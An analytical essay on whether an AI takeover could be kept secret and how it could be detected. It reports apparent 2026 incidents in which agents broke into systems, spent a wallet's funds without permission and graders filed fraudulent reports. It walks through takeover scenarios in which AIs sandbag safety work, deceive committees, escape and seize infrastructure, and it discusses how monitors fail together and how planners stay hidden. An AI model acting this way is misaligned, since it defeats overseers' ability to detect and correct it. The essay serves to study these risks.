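Small traces are sometimes enough to expose a secret operation. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, looked into a 75-cent error in the accounts for computer time. He eventually found a hacker in West Germany who was selling stolen files to the KGB. Missing information can be a trace too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to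 Stalin.

Most traces get much less attention. A bank sees payments without knowing what they are for, and a cloud company sees heavy computer use without knowing the reason. Each trace usually has an innocent explanation, so people might notice many pieces of a takeover without realising that one is under way.

An AI has some advantages over human plotters in keeping a plot secret, since it doesn't boast to friends and has no family to notice unexplained absences. But nearly everything it does passes through a computer that somebody owns, and most of those computers can keep a log.

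### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes made the best-known attempt to calculate how long people can keep a secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out long ago.

He assumes that one leak from anyone, deliberate or accidental, ends the secret. Each person has the same small chance *p* of leaking in a year, and nobody's behaviour affects anyone else's. In a group of *N* people, the chance that at least one leaks in a given year is then

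φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes treats φ as the yearly rate of leaks, so the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*)

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that were eventually exposed, assuming that each had reached a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it, and the agency had 30,000 staff. That gives 4.09 leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.2 per million. A scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI, with about 500 staff, gives 245 per million, 60 times the PRISM figure. Grimes used the PRISM figure because it was the most favourable to the plotters.

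If 1,000 people know a secret for five years, that rate gives a 2 percent chance of a leak, and the highest rate gives a 66 percent chance.

| People in the know for five years | Chance of a leak, lowest rate | Chance of a leak, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

Grimes soon had to publish a correction. His original equation multiplied the current rate of leaks by the time that had passed, which works only if the group stays the same size. For a group whose members were dying off, it made the chance of exposure rise and then fall again, as though a secret that had come out could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, adds up the risk over time instead:

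*L* = 1 − e^(−∫φ d*t*), with the integral running from 0 to *t*

The correction doesn't change the results for groups of constant size. But a takeover would probably involve recruiting people over time, so the corrected equation is the right one to use. If the number of people who knew about the plan grew steadily from zero to 1,000 over five years, the corrected equation would give about a 1 percent chance of a leak, and the original would give 2 percent.

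The corrected model has another oddity. It uses φ as the yearly leak rate, but φ is a probability and can't exceed one, so in the model even a huge conspiracy can't leak more than once a year on average. Grimes therefore finds that 714,000 drug company employees could hide a cancer cure for 3.17 years before the chance of exposure reached 95 percent. If the yearly rate were instead the number of people multiplied by each person's leak rate, the figure would be about one year. For a group of 1,000, the difference is negligible.

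### Why the rate may not fit

The bigger problem is the leak rate, *p*. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the input values "completely unsupportable". The calculation of *p* counts all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, but most presumably did not. If only 1,000 knew, the same calculation gives a rate 30 times higher, and the chance of a leak among 1,000 plotters within five years rises from 2 percent to 44 percent.

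The sample is also biased the other way, because all three cases are secrets that came out. Grimes accepts that this could make his estimate too high, but thinks his generous assumptions more than make up for it. That may be right for PRISM, but nobody can count the large secrets that never came out.

An official who discovered that a machine was about to overthrow every government would also have a much stronger reason to speak out than a forensic scientist with doubts about hair analysis. A planning system could reduce the risk of exposure by telling people very little. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people during the Second World War, and most of them didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Grimes counts only people who know enough to expose the secret, and for an AI takeover that number could be very small or zero.

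His model would then be of almost no use for estimating the danger to the planner, because it covers leaks by insiders but not discovery by outsiders such as Stoll, who knew nothing about the KGB when he started investigating.

### When most participants are AI systems

Nobody has measured a leak rate for AI agents, and a single rate would probably be misleading. Grimes assumes that people decide independently whether to leak, but copies of one model don't. None of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face incident told a human about it.

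An AI agent can reveal its plans unintentionally, because its developer normally records its actions and often its written reasoning. These records help expose a plan only if someone reads them. Suppose a plan produces 1,000 incriminating logs, and reviewers read one log in every thousand at random and recognise half of the incriminating ones they see. They would have about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one. If they read one in 100,000, the chance would fall to about 0.5 percent.

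People can't read much of what AI systems produce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set containing a fourth, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take a person about 4,000 years of full-time work. Automatic filters picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.

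The wider search found nothing else as serious, but its findings depend heavily on an AI reporting honestly on systems like itself. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, including some in which Claude bypassed website restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

Sometimes the relevant log doesn't exist. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting that switched off the company's safety filters for outside contractors also stopped it from recording which conversations the filters would have flagged. The setting was in place from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. The raw transcripts survived, but nobody had a reason to review them. If an AI copied itself to servers it controlled, its developer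 would have no logs of what it did there, so logging is most useful before an escape.

AI agents also try to hide things. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used deception. Oversight may get harder, because many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

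### How long discovery took in 2026

The clearest timeline comes from Australia. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government later released.

| Event | Date | Days after the breach |
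|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency reads the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions" of test and training runs. It took another four weeks to tell the Australians, and did so by writing to an inbox for public tip-offs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. The damage seems to have been small, as Albanese told reporters that the agent was not thought to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare,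 Albanese reveals* (2026).

Three months is a long time for an intruder that is trying to grow. A population of agents that doubled every two weeks (a rate chosen only for illustration) would increase about 95-fold in 92 days.

The delay in the Medicare case was not unusual. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that most happened in May or June and that the company found or disclosed them months later. On 26 June, for example, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. It had questioned in writing whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September, after the model's written reasoning had been in the logs for more than two months.

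None of these agents seems to have been planning anything beyond its task. A system trying to stay hidden for years would presumably write less down, so catching it would probably take longer than these delays suggest. But the delays come from a period when companies weren't looking very hard, and that has started to change.

Outsiders found one incident before OpenAI had mentioned it publicly. Its agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), independent researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after a Reuters story in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after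 report exposed another incident* quotes the company's defence that the field had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour.

### Whether warnings lead to action

Grimes's assumption that one leak ends a secret is doubtful even for secrets kept by people. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about problems in its forensic laboratory, and they ignored him for years. From 2000, the investor Harry Markopolos repeatedly told American regulators that Bernard Madoff's returns were impossible, but the fraud went on until 2008, when Madoff ran out of money and confessed.

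AI companies have made the same mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The staff on call traced the alarm to the agents and let the test continue. Hugging Face was breached in July, and OpenAI took a week to find out, according to Fortune (2026).

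The response was much stronger after the damage. OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, extended its monitoring and delayed a new model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests in August, after agents in one of them acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its work about two months later, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

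So warnings lead to action when someone has been harmed and the press has reported it, while ambiguous warnings lead to a meeting or to nothing. A competent planner would mostly produce ambiguous warnings, at least until it no longer needed to hide. Better detection would help, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. But the staff who saw the alarm in June had already detected the problem, and they needed a rule that required them to stop the test.

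### Who could resist

States have the most force. A government can seize servers, freeze bank accounts, arrest helpers, cut power to a data centre and, as a last resort, bomb it. But governments are slow to believe unusual reports, and their powers mostly end at the border.

Companies can act faster. An AI developer can stop its models within minutes, and banks and cloud providers can close an account the same day. But they lose money if they act on a false alarm, and a developer that reports its own model may face subpoenas and bad publicity.

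Rival AI systems can search more records than people can, and may understand an attacker's methods better. Members of the public are the largest group and usually the last to know. They can report odd requests, refuse work, strike or vote out a government that does nothing, but only once they have some idea of what is going on.

Like coup plotters, a planning system would only have to keep most of these groups unsure or divided until they could no longer act.

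### Buterin's argument that defences improve too

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes an assumption common in takeover stories, that the rest of the world stands still while one AI becomes enormously capable. His essay *My response to AI 2027* answers a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with diseases that spread silently. He points out that the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and argues that a civilization able to develop those cures should also be able to filter its air.

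He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing by three and stronger immunity by one and a half, for a combined factor of 18. That would just about stop measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, which spreads from each patient to about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Someone designing a pathogen could try to make it more contagious than measles, but constant genetic monitoring of the environment would make it much harder for the pathogen to spread undetected.

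Buterin expects defenders to win against hackers in the long run. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would do great damage, but software developers who have one too can find the bugs before releasing their code. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI can't produce secure code for critical systems, then superintelligence is much weaker than its believers think. To resist persuasion, he proposes that people, starting with politicians and officials, use their own AI systems to check what others tell them.

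His defences don't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already has a comfortable position might not attack if it saw a high chance of even partial failure.

Buterin lists three conditions for resisting a leading AI. First, local authorities must control physical security, and the AI must not secretly control all of those authorities. Second, the AI must be unable to hack every defence at once. Third, it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody prepares. He therefore wants capable AI spread among many owners, and distrusts plans to give one "good" project a decisive lead.

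The first condition is the most vulnerable. Critics reply that in the scenario Buterin attacks, the best AI systems are all allied, so they would also design the air filters and virus tests and could deliberately make them ineffective. His argument requires several independent powers, and it is uncertain whether they will survive AI progress.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he said this depends on whether an AI's percentage growth rate rises as it becomes more capable. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. If the rate rises with capability, the leader pulls away. For example, if each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, one that starts 10 percent ahead will be 11 times as capable as its rival by the time the rival has grown tenfold. A sudden discovery could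 have the same effect even faster.

Buterin admits that many of his measures are unrealistic in the short term. An attacker could strike before people have installed an air filter in every building, for example. Many owners of computer systems haven't even fixed old weaknesses, judging by the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported in November. His defences also do little against a planner that buys companies, hires people and wins contracts, which regulators and accountants would have to detect and stop.

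### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of the whole scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They expect people to keep control through ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring, limits on what each system can access, and circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong. In their view, a company wouldn't let an AI make important decisions until it had proved reliable on less important ones.

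They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing for disasters so that they do less harm. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this creates single points of failure. If everyone depended on three models, for example, a failure in one would affect a third of the world at once.

Making institutions more resilient is a sensible defense against most of the steps in a takeover. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is harder to blackmail, and a bank that requires two signatures is harder to fool. Such measures would lower the planner's chance of success at each step and give people more time to notice failures.

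But resilience depends on recovering and learning from the damage, which people couldn't do after a completed takeover. The argument about reliability is also incomplete, because an AI that wants power has every reason to behave well on small tasks. And the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect looks less certain after a year in which Anthropic came to rely on Claude for most of its code. They would reply that software companies are the easiest case, and armies and ministries are in fact much slower to adopt AI.

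### Deterrence between states

A different proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on governments' fear of each other. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, describe it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

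Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state is close to building an AI that would dominate the world, its rivals lose whether or not it keeps control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project first, with covert cyberattacks on its training runs or, if those failed, strikes on its data centres. Each state knows this, so none should make a reckless bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his colleagues think something like this already holds, and want states to stabilise it by making their intentions clear and building data centres away from cities.

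Takeover could be harder if several governments watched each other's largest AI projects and had plans ready to disable them, because a misaligned AI in one country would have enemies abroad that it couldn't order to stand down.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it sounds. A missile strike is obvious, but AI improves gradually, and it's hard to say which training run makes it dangerous. A rival that attacks too early starts a needless war, but if it waits, it may act too late. An attack on the leading companies' data centres would also probably leave most of the world's AI computers running.

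MAIM is also designed to deter governments. A government has cities and citizens to protect, and will probably notice if someone threatens them. An AI hiding in the computers of several countries may have nothing comparable to lose, and might even gain if two states attacked each other's data centres while its copies ran elsewhere. Deterrence could still make governments more careful about building such an AI, which may be its most useful effect here.

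### When defenders fail together

The personal AI assistants Buterin describes, a company's monitoring systems and a government's cyber defences all rely on AI to detect an attacking AI. If these defenders have the same flaws as the attacker, adding more of them may help very little.

Suppose five monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks. All five will miss the same attack once in 100,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies that miss the same attacks. A monitor that shares the attacker's aims is worse still, because it might recognise the attack and not report it.

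There is already some evidence of unreliable monitors. In one of OpenAI's June incidents, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, and the AI that graded its work didn't consistently mark this as wrong. On 6 October, another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found, according to Forlini. These were failures of judgement or honesty in single systems, and nobody has shown a monitor deliberately protecting an attacker because the two shared a goal.

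Using varied systems, as Drexler proposes, would help, but developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. The most independent monitor available might be an older model that a stronger attacker could fool.

Rivals may also fail to work together. Discovering a plot takes only one alert defender, but removing every copy of an AI takes nearly all of them. If five countries host copies and each has an independent 80 percent chance of acting in time, at least one will almost certainly do so, but the chance that all five will is only 33 percent. A government might hesitate because the warning came from an enemy and acting on it would mean shutting down its own best systems. Companies have similar doubts about each other. A rival AI could join the attacker if it expected a better deal from an AI than from people.

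In one encouraging case, an AI company learned from a rival. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published an account of three break-ins by Claude and urged other labs to do the same. But Anthropic only had to read its own logs, and switching off its best models while competitors kept theirs running would have been a much greater sacrifice.

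## Published takeover scenarios, step by step

A few writers have tried to combine all these parts in one story. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and two colleagues (2025), is the most detailed, and is the scenario Buterin was answering. The five ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote a hopeful ending, in which the leading AI company slows down, and another in which it keeps racing. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them.

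### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, obtains an OpenBrain model in February 2027 and stays close behind. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow range of subjects the training couldn't distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance.

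OpenBrain has told Agent-4 to design its successor. Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4, so it doesn't try to escape. Meanwhile, it deliberately does poor work on the few lines of safety research that might expose it.

OpenBrain catches it anyway. An older model finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety tasks when random noise disturbs its network, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity show it thinking about takeover and deception when it has no reason to. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. Someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, Congress sends out subpoenas, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to continue, with quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear.

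Agent-5, the successor, arrives in November with the sole goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. It wins the committee's trust with good work and carefully chosen evidence, and is soon advising cabinet members, generals and senior members of Congress. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

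In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a joint system, Consensus-1. The public believes it works for the good of both nations, but it serves the two AIs. In 2030, when its factories need the land that people live on, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

People lose the ability to overrule the AI long before the diseases kill them. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, more than two years before the diseases. The politics of late 2027 are therefore the important part of the story for a claim about takeover.

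The political methods in *AI 2027* are fairly ordinary. The scenario deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into whatever it wants. *AI 2027* claims the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to accept, since a typical lobbyist could not keep a committee, a cabinet and an army satisfied for two years while hiding a second aim from all of them. The plot also depends on exceptional ability in AI research, because Agent-4 has to work out how to build a more capable AI that reliably shares its maker's goals, a problem that defeated OpenBrain's researchers.

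The robots are another weak point. Manufacturers shipped roughly 5,300 humanoid robots a month in the third quarter of 2026, so output would have to double about every four months to reach the story's million a month by the end of 2028. The comparison is rough, because the story's robots are not all humanoid and a superintelligence runs the factories. The story's precedent is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks.

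The peace deal is meant to let AI systems with different aims trust each other. The two AIs jointly design a system that will always obey their treaty, then let it gradually replace them both. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own computers that already obey the treaty, as well as everything the other side has. This makes cheating dangerous once the process is well under way, but much less so at the start, when hardly any computers have changed over. The deal also works only if the AIs can reliably set another system's goals.

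The committee's vote is the most important step. OpenBrain could still have switched Agent-4 off, and the vote would have been a tie if one member had changed sides. It is believable enough that leaders would keep going when the evidence is ambiguous, since in 2026 OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to their own agents and let the test continue. However, OpenBrain's committee decides after its own researchers have warned of a serious chance of takeover, and while the press and Congress are watching.

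### U3 and Sable

The abstract of Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) describes a faster version of a similar plot. It begins in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. A loop of self-improvement produces a far more powerful model, U3, which automates its company's research. Some people worry that they can't follow U3's reasoning, but they are largely ignored because the company is competing hard with its rivals, and the United States with other countries. U3 develops aims of its own while appearing cooperative. Once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure. The story goes on to a war between the United States and China, and then to biological weapons.

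U3 has to hide its actions better than the AI in *AI 2027* does. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain finds evidence against its AI and gives it more power anyway, whereas U3 takes over its company's infrastructure without permission. This step matters most because the company then has to rely on systems that U3 controls to find out what U3 is doing.

The third story takes up one of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts how, in the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. Sable remembers what it learns and performs better the more machines it runs on at once. A video version of the story left out both abilities. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be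 dangerous enough without them.

Sable escapes from Galvanic and at first has to rely on fairly ordinary means, such as money and human helpers. Later it uses an engineered disease, which makes people depend on AI for treatment. It eventually becomes a superintelligence with technology that nobody can resist.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the slow middle part is necessary. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online material, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. They compare such a jump to the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world learned of the atomic bomb. The story therefore uses ordinary tools partly to make it easier to follow. The outcome depends on superintelligence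 and what it invents, as in Yudkowsky's older scenario about molecular machines.

*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls the moment when Galvanic carries on despite the warning signs "in a sense, the point of no return", because once a superhumanly smart AI with alien preferences has escaped, it is too late. This is more convincing for a very capable AI than for the Sable of the middle chapters, which was written to be relatively unintelligent for as long as possible. People might still catch an escaped AI that needs money and helpers.

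### Handing over the economy willingly

The 2023 story that ends with human experts seeing false information on their screens, as at Natanz, involves less open conflict than any of these scenarios. It begins with an AI that gives an AI company excellent strategic advice. The company keeps this adviser secret to protect its lead. The adviser then hacks rival companies and puts copies of itself into their best systems, so people in several countries believe they have separate AIs when they all have the same one. Alternatively, it bribes the rival AIs. Some companies get scared and shut down their advisers, but then fall behind their competitors.

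One of the companies starts selling useful robots and drones. They are profitable and impressive, so many people support them. Within a few years the United States, China and Russia all depend on them for their economies and armies, perhaps because the AI has provoked a war that makes every government afraid of automating more slowly than its enemies. By then nobody can understand what is going on without AI, and the AI controls what people see.

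In this version, the hard part is automating the economy. The scenario could take twenty years and does not require a sudden jump in ability after the first superhuman AI, though a slower pace would make it easier for people to start cooperating against the danger.

This scenario is the purest version of the planner claim, because people build every tool and hand it over for sensible reasons. Its most important step is that a single AI, or an alliance of AIs, secretly gains control of all the leading companies. If one good system stayed independent, its owners could use it to check what the others reported. The story covers this step only briefly, although it would require breaking into the world's best-defended AI companies, in at least two countries, without leaving a trace.

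| | *AI 2027* | Clymer | Sable | Willing handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Researcher inside the leading AI company | Researcher inside an AI company | New reasoning model at one company | Secret adviser to an AI company |
| Tools | Office politics, lobbying, an arms race, robots, disease | Deception, war, disease | Money, human helpers, disease, new technology | Good advice, hacking, robots, perhaps war |
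| Computers and money | OpenBrain's, then two governments' | The company's | Galvanic's, then outside sources | Those of all the leading companies |
| Human helpers | Officials, investors and factory workers | Staff who put their worries aside | Managers who carry on, then outsiders | Competing companies and governments |
| How secrecy holds | Partly fails, but the evidence is ambiguous | U3 seems cooperative and its reasoning is unreadable | Sable escapes and hides | People see false information |
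| Decisive step | The 6–4 vote | Secret control of the infrastructure | Galvanic ignores the warning signs | Secret control of every leading AI |
| What the outcome rests on | Ordinary influence by an exceptional AI | Superintelligence, then a weapon | Superintelligence and its inventions | Ordinary tools that people hand over |

The AI uses disease to kill people in three of the four stories, and could use disease or military drones in the fourth. So in these stories the AI mostly uses ordinary tools to take control and then an exceptional weapon to kill people. RAND's view that engineered diseases would leave many survivors is a good objection to the final step, but not to the earlier ones.

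### Secrecy, speed and competence

Critics object that such stories assume, without explaining how, that the AI can act quickly, secretly and well at every step. One criticism covers three of these assumptions in detail: that more thinking produces much faster science, that an AI could develop new weapons quickly, and that it could manage large numbers of people.

The critics point out that scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, with no obvious acceleration in scientific progress. They also object to the comparison with AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go within days by playing against itself. They argue that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and that scientific research can't be done through self-play in the same way.

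They note that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production, and an American aircraft carrier took about ten years to build and fit out. A designer of a new disease would have to test it on living things and would want to be sure it worked the first time. All of this takes specialised equipment and practical experience, and is difficult to do in secret.

The critics argue that leaders such as Napoleon won loyalty through their presence and victories, which would be hard for an AI on a screen to match. It could use a human front man, but would then depend on him. If it relied on bribes, a government could freeze its accounts.

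Defenders of the stories reply that skill can replace a lot of trial and error. For example, expert speedrunners, who try to finish a video game as fast as possible, beat good ordinary players by a wide margin even without exploiting faults in the game. Defenders also argue that, of the many possible technologies, an AI would need only one that takes more thought than testing. They say that many people in history have ruled through front men who stayed loyal. They expect the AI to have social skills because it would have read most of the internet and talked to millions of people.

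The last point has held up best, since Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI models out-argued champion debaters in text. The speedrunning comparison undermines the argument it is meant to support, because speedrunners get fast by playing the same game hundreds of times, and nobody can practise taking over the world. The objection about front men is only partly answered, because some stayed loyal but others got rid of the person who controlled them.

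*AI 2027* avoids many of these objections by making the AI's work legal. Agent-5 doesn't need a secret laboratory or a front man because two governments give it land, money and workers. The criticism about speed still applies, because Agent-5 promises that within a few months it will have weapons that can resist whatever China produces in that time. If the weapons took as long to develop as the F-35, the arms race would last into the 2040s, and the committee's successors would have years to reconsider.

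*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a different complaint about the Sable story, that Yudkowsky and Soares argue through parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. It adds that nearly every chapter of their book opens with an allegory or is itself a story. Other readers dislike how often Sable gets ahead through a clever trick. They also note that Galvanic's earlier methods of control had worked, and that the story treats this mainly as a reason for the company to become complacent. Past success with weaker models is some evidence that the methods work, though it becomes less relevant as the models improve.

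### One route among many

The usual reply to such criticism is that a story illustrates only one of many routes, so showing that Sable's plan would fail at the third step doesn't rule out a plan with a different third step. *AI 2027* makes a similar point about its own scenario, comparing predicting the strategy of an AI that is better than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Its team explored many other branches and invites readers to write their own.

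AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is one such alternative. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind, which the group thought was closer to the real industry at the start of 2026. Close competitors could help expose a misaligned AI. They also give any one company more to lose by stopping, which was the argument that won the vote in the original scenario.

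The reply about many routes is right that a weak step in one story doesn't make takeover unlikely. But extra routes, like backup methods, help an AI much less when they can all fail together. The routes in these four stories can, because they all require that people build an AI far more capable than themselves, that its aims differ from theirs, and that they keep using it. If the chance of all that happening were 20 percent, the combined chance of takeover by routes that depend on it could not exceed 20 percent, however many there were.

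The reply also makes the argument hard to test. If every objection to a story leads to a new story, no objection counts against the conclusion. Someone who relies on this reply should name a step that every route needs and accept that blocking that step would block every route. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less do this when they name Galvanic's decision to continue as the point of no return.

### What a story can show about probability

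Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

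Readers can easily make the same mistake with a takeover story. *AI 2027* describes itself as one of many possible futures. Each of its steps may look reasonable, but there are so many that events are very unlikely to follow the story closely.

Takeover can still be more likely than any one story about it, because many different plots can end the same way. If fifty mutually exclusive stories each had a 0.2 percent chance, the total would be 10 percent. A single story can therefore give only a lower limit on the probability of takeover, and usually a very low one. To estimate that probability, someone would also have to count the other routes, which nobody knows how to do.

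A detailed story is more useful than an outline for finding out what a takeover depends on. To explain who builds the robots, *AI 2027* needs an arms race, and the arms race requires generals who trust Agent-5. An outline that said only "the AI gains control of the military" would have left out these steps. Dates also help, because readers can check them.

### How the dates have held up

*AI 2027* is the only one of the three main stories with a detailed record. The year in the title is the one its authors thought most likely for human-level AI when they published in April 2025, but their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035.

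In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The best score on a well-known programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, against a prediction of 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

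The self-assigned grade was poor, even though people who grade their own predictions may be generous. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, gives each prediction its own page with evidence for and against. It uses the authors' grades as one reference point, so the two assessments aren't fully separate.

In 2026, real events began to catch up with the story, which gives OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue for that year. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, so at least one of them was earning at a rate of $50 billion a year or more. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated the overall pace of events at 70 to 90 percent of the story's.

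Then METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Even with its most aggressive settings, their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. They all now expect that 2027 will bring an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

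The new forecast depends heavily on that one uncertain estimate for one company, and the forecasters published it in a hurry. Their forecasts have also moved a lot. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August it moved again, to November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. Still, Todd found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred over this period, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

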